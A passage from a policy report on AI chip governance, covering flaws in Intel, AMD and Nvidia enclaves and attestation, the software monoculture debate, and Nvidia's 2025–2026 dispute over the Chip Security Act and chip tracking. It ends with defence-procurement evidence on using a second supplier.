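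In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that Intel's and AMD's designs also do not guarantee freshness. The processor can confirm that the data in its memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so it may accept an old value as the latest one. The weakness affects Intel's TDX and server version of SGX, as well as AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers could also forge the attestation report.

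| Result | Guarantee that failed | Products | Physical access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Secrecy, and attestation through it | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia GPU attestation | Yes |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Secrecy, correctness and attestation | AMD SEV-SNP | No |
| DDRop, 2026 | Freshness, and attestation on TDX | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes |

Intel and AMD responded to the TEE.fail attack by saying they had never promised to protect against it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Cloud customers can mostly accept this because the provider guards the building. A regulator who used these enclaves against a chip's owner would need them to withstand physical attacks, which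 their makers explicitly exclude.

AMD has also been inconsistent about which flaws it fixes. It declined to fix the flaw described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* because the attacker needed physical access. It did release fixes for the flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which also required physical access, and called them an extra layer of defence. These fixes helped customers, but customers couldn't have demanded them. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the maker holds residual control over which flaws it repairs.

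Makers usually repair flaws that break their own security promises, as AMD did with the one in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which could let a malicious cloud operator interfere with a customer's protected machine. Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, also broke the maker's promises. It needed no physical access and worked every time. A software flaw like this is more serious for chip governance because an owner with thousands of servers can exploit it on all of them with little extra effort, whereas a physical attack takes someone's time at each machine.

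All of this is laboratory work, and The Hacker News (2025) noted that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail elsewhere. The results most weaken proposals to prove facts about a training run from inside an enclave. A simple location check could rely on the GPU's own key, so it would not necessarily inherit a weakness in the main processor.

Another flaw reported in 2026 would affect every chipmaker's customers, so switching from Intel to AMD would not have helped. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues studied a common protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, and found that a customer could verify a genuine server but still send data to a compromised one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the protocol establishes what software a server runs but not where the server is.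 The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the problem. A regulator has to solve the same problem for chips, since a signed reply from a genuine GPU is of little use if the regulator can't tell which machine it is dealing with.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

Seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger et al., 2003) that relying on one design is itself a security risk. The paper was about Microsoft, whose Windows system had 94% of the US market for consumer client software in 2002. They borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. They pointed out that spare copies protect against random breakdowns, but only a different design protects against a flaw that all the copies share. They proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of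 the installed base in a government or a critical industry.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) warned that trusted computing, a plan to use hardware to verify the software on a computer, could become the strongest form of customer lock-in yet, with security as the excuse. Trusted platform modules came out of that plan, and in 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw in those made by Infineon.

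The trade association that published the argument had already campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, and critics disputed the argument itself. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that airlines standardise their aircraft despite the risk of a design defect, because every extra type costs money to maintain. Bradner (2004) called the worry "accurate but irrelevant". With ten suppliers, a flaw in one supplier's product would expose only a tenth of an organisation, but hardly anyone could name more than three makers of operating systems for personal computers. Bradner's objection applies almost unchanged to AI chips.

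In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of the seven who made the original argument against monoculture, conceded that it had underrated the drawbacks of diversity. He reasoned that one system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by ordinary administrators. He added that two or three varieties give very little of the protection that potato farmers get from hundreds. And since a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, adding a second kind of component can make it less secure.

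A workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to standardise its desktop computers, sorted these claims by type of attack. The workshop was chaired by Fred Schneider of Cornell (not to be confused with Schneier). *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that a uniform system protects against setup errors, because experts can get one configuration right, but makes matters worse when the product itself is flawed. Diversity makes matters worse when machines trust each other, because an attacker can break into the weakest one and use it to reach the others. The experts had no data on how common each type of attack was, so they could not say which effect was largest. They recommended keeping the standard desktop and making small random changes to each copy of the software, so that an attack that worked on one copy would crash on the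 next.

Each AI chip already has its own key, so a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip. Separate keys give less protection when they share a flaw. Each Estonian card had its own key too, but the same faulty Infineon library had generated them all.

The comparison with Windows is also imperfect. Geer and his co-authors most feared a worm that jumps from one computer to the next, but a flaw in an AI chip doesn't spread by itself. Somebody has to decide to exploit it, so the risk to chip governance depends on who would do that and which chips they can get.

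### When several designs help and when they hurt

Suppose a government accepts three chip designs, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%. For n independent designs, each with probability p of a serious flaw, these chances are pⁿ and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

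In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), Geer applied the second formula to a company with 5,000 computers in which one infection spreads to the rest. A 1 in 7,200 risk of infection for each computer is enough to give the company an even chance of an outbreak.

Which formula matters depends on what the government fears. If it fears losing the system altogether, three designs are far better than one, because the chance of having no working design falls from 10% to 0.1%. Estonia was in this position when it suspended its cards, and the phone service kept some people connected. If the government fears evasion, three designs are worse than one. A smuggler who can choose which chips to buy needs only one design with a broken check, and the chance that at least one exists rises from 10% to 27.1%. With either one design or three, an average of 10% of the chips have a flaw.

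The independence assumption is doubtful because DDRop showed that Intel's and AMD's products lack the same guarantee. The last two columns of the table show the results if about half of each design's 10% risk comes from a cause all the designs share, such as a common standard or type of memory.

| Designs accepted | All fail, independent flaws | At least one fails, independent flaws | All fail, half the risk shared | At least one fails, half the risk shared |
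|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% | 5.0% | 27.5% |

Shared causes of failure remove most of the continuity benefit of using several designs. With three designs, the chance that all of them fail is 5%, compared with 0.1% if they failed independently, and a fourth or fifth design barely reduces it. An evader still has better odds than against a single design. The 10% chance of failure for each design is only an illustration. Judging by the record of Intel's and AMD's enclaves, the true figure over a chip's lifetime is probably a good deal higher.

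The evader's advantage depends on how many chips it needs. If three makers each sell a third of 20 million chips and one maker's design is flawed, a smuggler who wants 100,000 chips needs only 1.5% of that maker's output, but one who wants 8 million can't get them all from that maker. If every maker used the flawed design, any chip on the market would do. Diversity therefore makes evasion harder on the scale of a whole industry, but easier for smaller evaders, who need only one design to be flawed and are probably more common.

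Two makers can also be worse than one on a single machine if the protection needs both to work. Nvidia's enclave, for example, depends on Intel's or AMD's, and if each side has an independent 10% chance of failing, the protection fails 19% of the time. Requiring a chip to pass two separate checks of the same fact, such as a location check and an unannounced visit, makes evasion harder. An evader must defeat both, which happens 1% of the time if each check has an independent 10% chance of being defeated. However, an honest owner gets into trouble whenever either check breaks down.

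The arithmetic also leaves out the government's response. If, as Schneier advises, testers guarded one basket well and so halved the risk of a single design, an evader would have a 5% chance instead of 27.1%. But a government with one design can hardly withdraw its approval once someone finds a flaw, because that would stop every sale or leave every honest data centre unable to prove anything. Officials would be tempted to wait for a patch, much as the Pentagon had little choice but to accredit GlobalFoundries. With three designs, they could suspend the broken one and keep two-thirds of the supply. The evader could then exploit the flaw only until the regulator heard of it, though Infineon knew of its flaw for months before its customers did.

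## Nvidia and the tracking of exported AI chips, 2025 to 2026

A government needs chip makers to build the safeguard, whether it accepts one chip design or several. The United States has sought one since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to stop buyers from diverting exported AI chips to China. Nvidia publicly argued against building controls into chips, then offered customers optional tracking software, and on 30 November 2026 announced that some customers would have to use it. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee under oath that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

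| Date | Congress and the administration | Nvidia and its industry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act | |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company |
| August 2025 | The administration arranges to take 15% of H20 sales to China | Nvidia publicly rejects back doors and kill switches |
| December 2025 | President Trump offers to allow H200 sales to China for a 25% share | Nvidia announces optional tracking software |
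| March 2026 | A House committee approves the bill 42 to 0 | The industry association calls tracking "potentially infeasible" |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to add the bill to the annual defence bill | |
| September 2026 | | Nvidia and AMD lobby to soften the defence bill's chip provisions |
| November 2026 | Commerce issues a new export rule | Huang resigns and returns, and Nvidia makes tracking compulsory for some foreign customers |
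| 3 December 2026 | The last senator whose consent was needed backs the bill | Huang testifies |

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton's version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make exporters add location verification to AI chips. It also required them to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main clause, which gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" in every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

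The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce chooses which kind is acceptable. The options include periodic audits at the buyer's site, assurances from the company, and a signal from the chip showing its location. All of these are ways to find out where a chip is, and none would switch it off.

Commerce's choice could therefore matter more than the vote in Congress. Requiring the signal would make every GPU report its location when it came online, while accepting company assurances would change very little. Periodic audits would not have to be unannounced, so the owner might know when inspectors were coming and, as Rehman points out, could move incriminating equipment before they arrived.

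The clause also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A technique nobody has built is hard to call feasible, so the one-year requirement probably can't cover hardware that still needs years of research, such as the guarantee processor. The wording therefore gives chip makers some influence over the requirement before it exists. A maker can reduce what Commerce can demand by putting off work on a strong location check, and if it already offers a weak one, that product may become the standard.

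Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadline from 180 days to a year, but gives no evidence. Avellar and Grunewald, whose plan depends on the location check, also allow about a year to develop it. The committee could have arrived at the same figure by asking engineers, so the change is weak evidence of capture.

### Back doors, kill switches and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had made so that it could sell to China under American rules. The agency pointed out that American lawmakers were calling for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

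A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post that rejected back doors and kill switches altogether. He argued that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability no matter who it is meant for, because hackers and hostile states will look for it too. He cited the Clipper chip as a government project whose failure had shown this.

This is a good argument against a remote off switch, because an attacker who gained control of one could shut down hospitals and banks that run on Nvidia's chips. It is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act, which covers only a chip's location. Reber accepted some features of that kind, but he distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, such as the service that finds a lost phone. A location check that the owner can turn off is of little use against an owner who is smuggling, so Nvidia would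 accept tracking only in a form that wouldn't do what Cotton wanted.

The H20 complaint supports one part of Nvidia's case. No law required tracking, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any, yet the proposal alone was enough for Beijing to question the chip publicly. A chip maker can reasonably fear that an actual mandate would hurt its business more. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and even without Cotton's bill it might have found another reason to criticise the H20.

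Nvidia's actions described here were ordinary lobbying. The company stated its position openly and gave reasons that critics could answer. It feared losing foreign sales.

### What "infeasible" meant

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation.

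Foster, who wants the bill to pass, is the only source for what Nvidia's representatives told him. But Nvidia's behaviour is consistent with his account. In December 2025, three months before the association's objection, the company announced software that could show where its chips were.

Both statements could also be honest. The association represents many companies, and a chipmaker without Nvidia's certificates and servers would find a location check harder to build. The statements may also use "feasible" in different senses. Reporting the location of a cooperative customer's chips is easy, but the House text requires reliable verification, which has to work even when the owner has physical control of the chip and may reinstall older firmware. An engineer could therefore call location reporting feasible while a lawyer calls the mandate potentially infeasible.

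Even so, the episode shows the problem a government has when its supplier knows more than it does. As in the bargaining example, a supplier gains by overstating how hard the job is. Nvidia was not asking for money, but a legislature that believes a task is nearly impossible will accept a longer deadline and weaker wording. Congress could have asked an independent laboratory to test the software that Nvidia had already announced. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster said he did not ask the company why it wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

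### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's blog announcement described its software, Fleet Intelligence, as "opt-in" and presented it as a way for customers to manage their data centres. By May 2026 it was generally available for free, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a managed service that monitors the health of large groups of GPUs and validates their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains that the software estimates location from data the server reports and from the delay in its communications, which is the principle behind the timing checks described earlier. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

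On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software's records feed BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

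This is a real concession. Nvidia had offered the software as an option for almost a year, and made it compulsory for these customers less than three weeks after Huang's resignation and the day before he was due to face House investigators. Nvidia had evidently been unwilling to require it earlier, since the product already existed.

The change in Nvidia's position also shows how bargaining power shifts. Under the earlier formula, if the mechanism is worth 100 to the government and costs the supplier 20, and carrying out a threat would cost the government 10, the government gets the mechanism free only by credibly threatening the supplier with a loss of 130. For most of 2025 and 2026, the threat was a bill that had not reached the floor of either chamber. By late November, the threat included an investigation in both chambers, a bill likely to pass, and the prospect of losing the government's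 trust altogether.

But Nvidia decided what the concession would contain. The requirement is a condition Nvidia sets for its own customers, so it can change it. It doesn't apply to other chipmakers such as AMD and Google. It leaves out American cloud companies, and Nvidia's announcement doesn't extend it to foreign firms that buy chips for their own use. The customer runs the software and Nvidia runs the service behind it, so BIS would be auditing records from the two parties with the most to lose from a bad result.

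The coverage is also small. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each counted as three H100s, the total would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the roughly 20 million that all designers had sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement will increase the number of GPUs covered, but chips outside it will send data only if their owners opt in.

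Huang acknowledged another limit at the hearing, noting that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the technology (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A foreign neocloud that objects could buy another maker's chips, since only Nvidia has the rule. This is an argument for the bill, which would put every maker under the same requirement. Nvidia might come to prefer the bill too, for commercial reasons. If Commerce decided that Fleet Intelligence satisfied the law, Nvidia would comply from the first day while its rivals were still writing their software.

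### Megaspeed and the evidence of smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That uncertainty is a reason to want tracking. The middle estimate is larger than the 100,000 or so chips that Fleet Intelligence covered almost two years later. If smuggling continued at that rate, extending the bill's deadline from 180 days to a year would allow smugglers to move about 70,000 more chips without the mechanism the bill requires.

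The case that drew Congress's attention concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Media reports allege that chips sold to Megaspeed ended up in China. The journalist Charlie Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators are examining whether someone unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

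Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the Senate committee that it did so after data-centre inspections in which Megaspeed did not seem to "want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied when he said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

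Huang's account is consistent, because a supplier can be suspicious enough to stop selling to a customer without having proof that the customer broke the law. But it also shows how much an inspector can miss on a site visit when the owner controls which boxes the inspector sees. A location signal from each chip would have given Nvidia stronger evidence, provided that the signal was hard to fake.

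It also shows that the supplier learns about trouble before the regulator does. Nvidia did its own inspections and decided for itself what its impression justified. If chip makers run the location checks, their staff will face the same decision each time a chip replies too slowly. A duty to report suspicions promptly, like the one in Cotton's original bill, would matter as much as the technique used for the checks.

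Nvidia's defence deserves more weight than it got at the hearing. Jensen Huang (2026) said in his statement to the committee that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. He described a global team that vets sales, said the company would cooperate with any government inquiry into Megaspeed, and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also said that diversion seemed to occur after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. The end users are often not Nvidia's customers, so the company has no contract with them and no right to inspect them.

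Nvidia's argument that it can't see its end users is a fair description of the problem, and it would be true of any chip maker. But it also supports the mandate that Nvidia's trade association opposed. A feature inside the chip appeals to governments because the chip can still report after it has passed through four owners, and only Nvidia can put that feature in its chips.

The hearing raised doubts about how much Nvidia had tried to find out. Huang said the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent reporting. More than a year after sales to Megaspeed stopped, journalists had therefore found affiliates that Nvidia's own team had missed. Lawmakers also said that testimony from Nvidia's general counsel had differed from Huang's, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

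Warren also questioned whether Nvidia's export licence applications had accurately described the risk that the Chinese military would use its chips. Huang answered that the company had argued the military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Whether or not that was right, Nvidia was giving the government an assessment of its own product's danger. In Nolan McCarty's model of capture, an agency gets its information from the firms it regulates, and that is enough to produce lenient decisions.

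### The bill's route into the defence act

Cotton's bill had not become law on its own after more than a year, so its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the move in July 2026, along with two companion measures:

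- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

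*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. They had reason to expect success, because a year earlier Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the previous defence bill. That act would have required chip makers to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China.

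This time the lobbying failed, at least as of early December. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach all three bills to the defence package. Scott chairs the Banking Committee and had not previously signalled support for the bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that his was the last approval needed, since the House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress was expected to release the package within days. As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not law, and its final wording could still differ from the committee's version.

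An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the version that emerged during negotiations allows it with American permission. China will account for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, and the Dutch government has a say in how far ASML complies. The change looks like the result of the bargaining power expected of a sole supplier backed by a foreign government. The drafters may also have softened the bill because a total ban would be harder for allies to accept.

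Nvidia's public position has meanwhile changed. In its 30 November announcement, the company said it trusted Congress and the administration to limit what it may sell to countries of concern, and had always supported giving American customers the best chips first. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang said he did not recall the comment that Banks attributed to him. Nvidia could support the principle and still oppose a bill that would enforce it, but its commitment would have been easier to believe if it had proposed its own bill.

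### The government's share of sales to China

While Congress was trying to restrict Nvidia's exports, the administration arranged to take a share of the proceeds. In August 2025 it negotiated 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff. In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements.

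If Nvidia sold $10 billion worth of H200 chips in China under licence, the US government would collect $2.5 billion. It would collect nothing if it refused the licences or if the chips were smuggled. The revenue share therefore gives the government a reason to approve more sales and to catch smugglers, which should make officials more hostile to the AI Overwatch Act than to the Chip Security Act.

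The amounts are small for now. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. That is about 3% of what its average quarterly revenue would be if it reached the $1 trillion it has suggested for 2025 to 2027. The government therefore has little financial reason to bend its rules, but the arrangement would matter again if sales resumed.

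The state's interest goes beyond money. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed chip exports at their October 2025 summit, before the easing, so the administration may have been using Nvidia's products to bargain with China. It also has a political interest in the company's success. On 20 November 2026, while the investigations were under way, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

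Congress wanted a safeguard from Nvidia, while the president wanted sales. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may now have to bargain. When the branches of government disagree, a supplier doesn't need much power of its own, because it can side with the branch that asks less of it, as Nvidia did over the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

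### Huang's return and the test for capture

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports of his undisclosed ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him before the end of the month. He told the Senate that Trump had called him twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return.

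The most unusual event in the record is that senior officials were willing to vouch to Nvidia's directors for Huang, whom Congress was about to question and whose company's missing chips federal investigators were trying to trace. A BIS employee deciding whether Nvidia's location records looked suspicious would know that the White House wanted Huang in his job, which could discourage strict enforcement even if nobody gave an order. This is not evidence that anyone has relaxed a rule, and the administration could reply that it wanted stable leadership at a company that the American AI industry depends on.

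Carpenter and Moss's test also requires a stated public interest and evidence that the industry caused policy to depart from it. The removal of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 comes closest to meeting the test, since Nvidia wanted the act removed and spent money to that end. But the act had never become law, so there was no settled statement of the public interest for policy to depart from. The White House also had its own reasons to oppose the act while it was negotiating with China.

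The H200 decision meets the first requirement a little better, because the 2022 export controls had a stated purpose and the decision loosened them. The evidence on cause is weaker. Nvidia argued for such sales, but the summit with Xi or the 25% share could also explain the decision.

Policy has moved against Nvidia in late 2026. In November Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The three bills then went into the defence package. Losing this much in a month doesn't fit strong capture. Weak capture remains possible, because Nvidia and its allies may have delayed useful rules for a year or more, and nothing in the record suggests that Congress would have acted this quickly without the scandal.

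By December 2026 the United States had built nothing that relied on Nvidia's tracking, so the episode isn't a case of hold-up either. With the chips not yet shipped and the law not yet written, the government was in the strongest position it is likely to have, and it still took 18 months to get software that covers a small part of Nvidia's sales. That is a poor sign for the later stage, when Commerce will need updates to chips already in use and attention to the scandal will have faded.

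Nvidia's reduced sales in China bring in the $5 million that Banks mentioned in less than five hours, so the company could afford to contest every rule that follows from the bill. Most of those rules would come from Commerce, where fewer people are watching. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. His department would choose between signals, audits and company assurances, and that choice will be better evidence of regulatory capture than anything in the record so far. Commerce would have to explain accepting company assurances when Nvidia already has software that does more.

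## Evidence on ways to reduce the dependence

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to decide how much of the work to leave to chip makers. It could encourage a second supplier, have an independent body do the checking, ask makers to publish their designs, or test chips and monitor data centres without the makers' help. Most of the evidence on these options comes from other industries, such as fighter engines and pollution control, and some of it applies poorly to AI chips.

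### A second supplier

A second source mainly reduces a supplier's bargaining power. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival's offer cut the government's price from 60 to 27.5, but the example assumed a rival already existed, and in practice the buyer often has to create one. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models how the Pentagon might do this. In the model, the company that developed a weapon makes the first batch under contract, then a second company bids against it for the rest.

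The newcomer is at a disadvantage because unit costs tend to fall as a manufacturer makes more of a product, an effect called the experience curve. The developer already has production experience, so it can win the auction by bidding just below the newcomer's higher cost. The developer also knows its own costs better than the government does. In the model, the government gets honest cost figures by threatening to switch to an even more expensive alternative weapon, which works only if the government would really carry out the threat.

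Dividing an order costs money too, because neither company gets as much practice. On an 85% experience curve, each doubling of output cuts the average unit cost by 15%. If two companies each make half the order, their average cost is 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 times that of one company making all of it, so the government gains only if competition saves more than that 18%. On a 95% curve the penalty is only about 5%. The penalty could be very large for a whole AI chip, because every new design costs a great deal before the first sale, but it would be small for a location check, which is cheap to develop.

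The US Air Force ran the best-known contest of this kind in the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of the F100 engine, which powered the F-15 and F-16 fighters. After the Navy cancelled its share of the engine order, the Air Force had to renegotiate and pay $522 million more, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. The smaller order would have raised the unit cost anyway, so Pratt & Whitney's bargaining power explains only part of the increase. The engine also wore out quickly, and soon after it entered service in 1974 it began to stall in ways that forced pilots to restart it in flight. The Air Force put $82.5 million from Congress and $33 million from another engine project into a rival engine from General Electric, which together came to less than a quarter of the earlier cost increase.

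In 1984 the Air Force split its order, buying General Electric engines for the F-16 and Pratt & Whitney engines for the F-15. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the split cost more than buying every engine from either company. The Air Force accepted the extra cost because it expected cheaper engines in later rounds, more responsive contractors, a bigger production base and protection against disruption. A 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that it got at least some of these benefits. The minimum interval between overhauls of the engine's hottest parts rose from 1,800 cycles to 4,000, and the magazine reports that the Air Force paid much less once competition began.

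Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, attribute the success of these engine programs partly to low technical risk, since both companies were making small changes to existing engines. AI chips are similar in that AMD and Google already make competing products, so a government wouldn't have to create a rival from nothing. It would only have to make sure that the rival's chips could do the same governance job. A major difference is that the Air Force was the main customer for these engines, while governments are not the main customers for AI chips.

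The record on missiles is more mixed. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech paper, examined prices in four missile programmes and found that all four lost money by using two manufacturers. But Lyon's *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006) found that the Pentagon added a second maker more often after the first had quality problems, so some of those programmes might have been expensive anyway. After correcting for this, Lyon found that a second source significantly reduced costs. Lyon's earlier *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000) found no savings for simple missiles, but lower unit costs by the seventh year for complex ones. An AI chip is complex, but it is obsolete by its seventh year, so a second maker of the same chip would probably never pay for itself. A standard that lasts through several generations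 of chips has a better chance of doing so.

Suppliers' responsiveness may matter more to a regulator than price. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), an evidence review for the Pentagon, concluded that competition had not driven prices down to cost. It had made contractors more innovative and more responsive, meaning more willing to anticipate problems and to solve ones the contract didn't mention. With the C-17 transport plane, the pressure came from an existing aircraft that the Pentagon could have bought instead. A regulator needs this responsiveness when smugglers find a new way to fake a chip's location.

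Maintaining a second supplier takes political patience. In 2005 the Pentagon gave General Electric a $2.4 billion contract to develop an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter, then withdrew its support four months later to save money in the short term. In 2009, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* estimated that the F-35 might make up 95% of the country's manned fighters by 2035, so nearly the whole fleet could depend on one engine supplier. Congress kept the project going for several years against the Pentagon's wishes, but the Pentagon ended it in 2011. By then the government had spent about $3 billion, and officials estimated that finishing would cost another $2.9 billion. Pratt & Whitney is still the only supplier. In 2021 dozens of F-35s had no working engine, mainly because the repair depots couldn't keep up. A second engine might have eased the shortage,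 but only if it had come with its own depots.

The closest case to AI chips comes from a private buyer, IBM. It chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, released in 1981, and insisted that another manufacturer be able to supply the chip. In 1982 Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement to exchange technology, and AMD made Intel's designs under licence. The arrangement lasted until the 386 processor of 1985, which Intel decided not to share. AMD went to arbitration in 1987 and won in 1992, and the California Supreme Court upheld the award in 1994. But AMD had no 386 of its own on sale until 1991, so Intel faced no competing 386 from AMD for more than five years, despite a contract that required sharing. IBM even owned a stake in Intel at the time, slightly larger than the one the US government bought in 2025.

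In the long run, though, IBM's demand benefited everyone who buys processors. AMD survived as a maker of compatible chips, so Nvidia's enclave can now work with either an Intel or an AMD processor.

The American military once required chip suppliers to develop domestic second sources for identical parts and to share manufacturing knowledge with them, according to *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023). Historians credit the policy with helping new firms enter the industry in the 1960s and 1970s. But the government bought essentially all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1962 and still more than a third in 1968, so suppliers had good reason to comply. The military's share today is below 1%. *Back to the Future* also warns that small or uncertain orders rarely justify the cost of qualifying a new supplier, and it advises the Pentagon to secure rights to technical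 data as early as possible. For AI chips, that would mean setting an open format for chips' replies to location checks before chipmakers ship their own.

Adding a second chip supplier does not reduce dependence for chips already in use, because only the original maker can sign their firmware. It makes a governance scheme less fragile if one maker leaves or ships a flawed product, but it also gives smugglers another design to choose from, as the three-design example showed. It does little to prevent regulatory capture, because rival chip makers can lobby for the same lenient rule.

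### An independent operator

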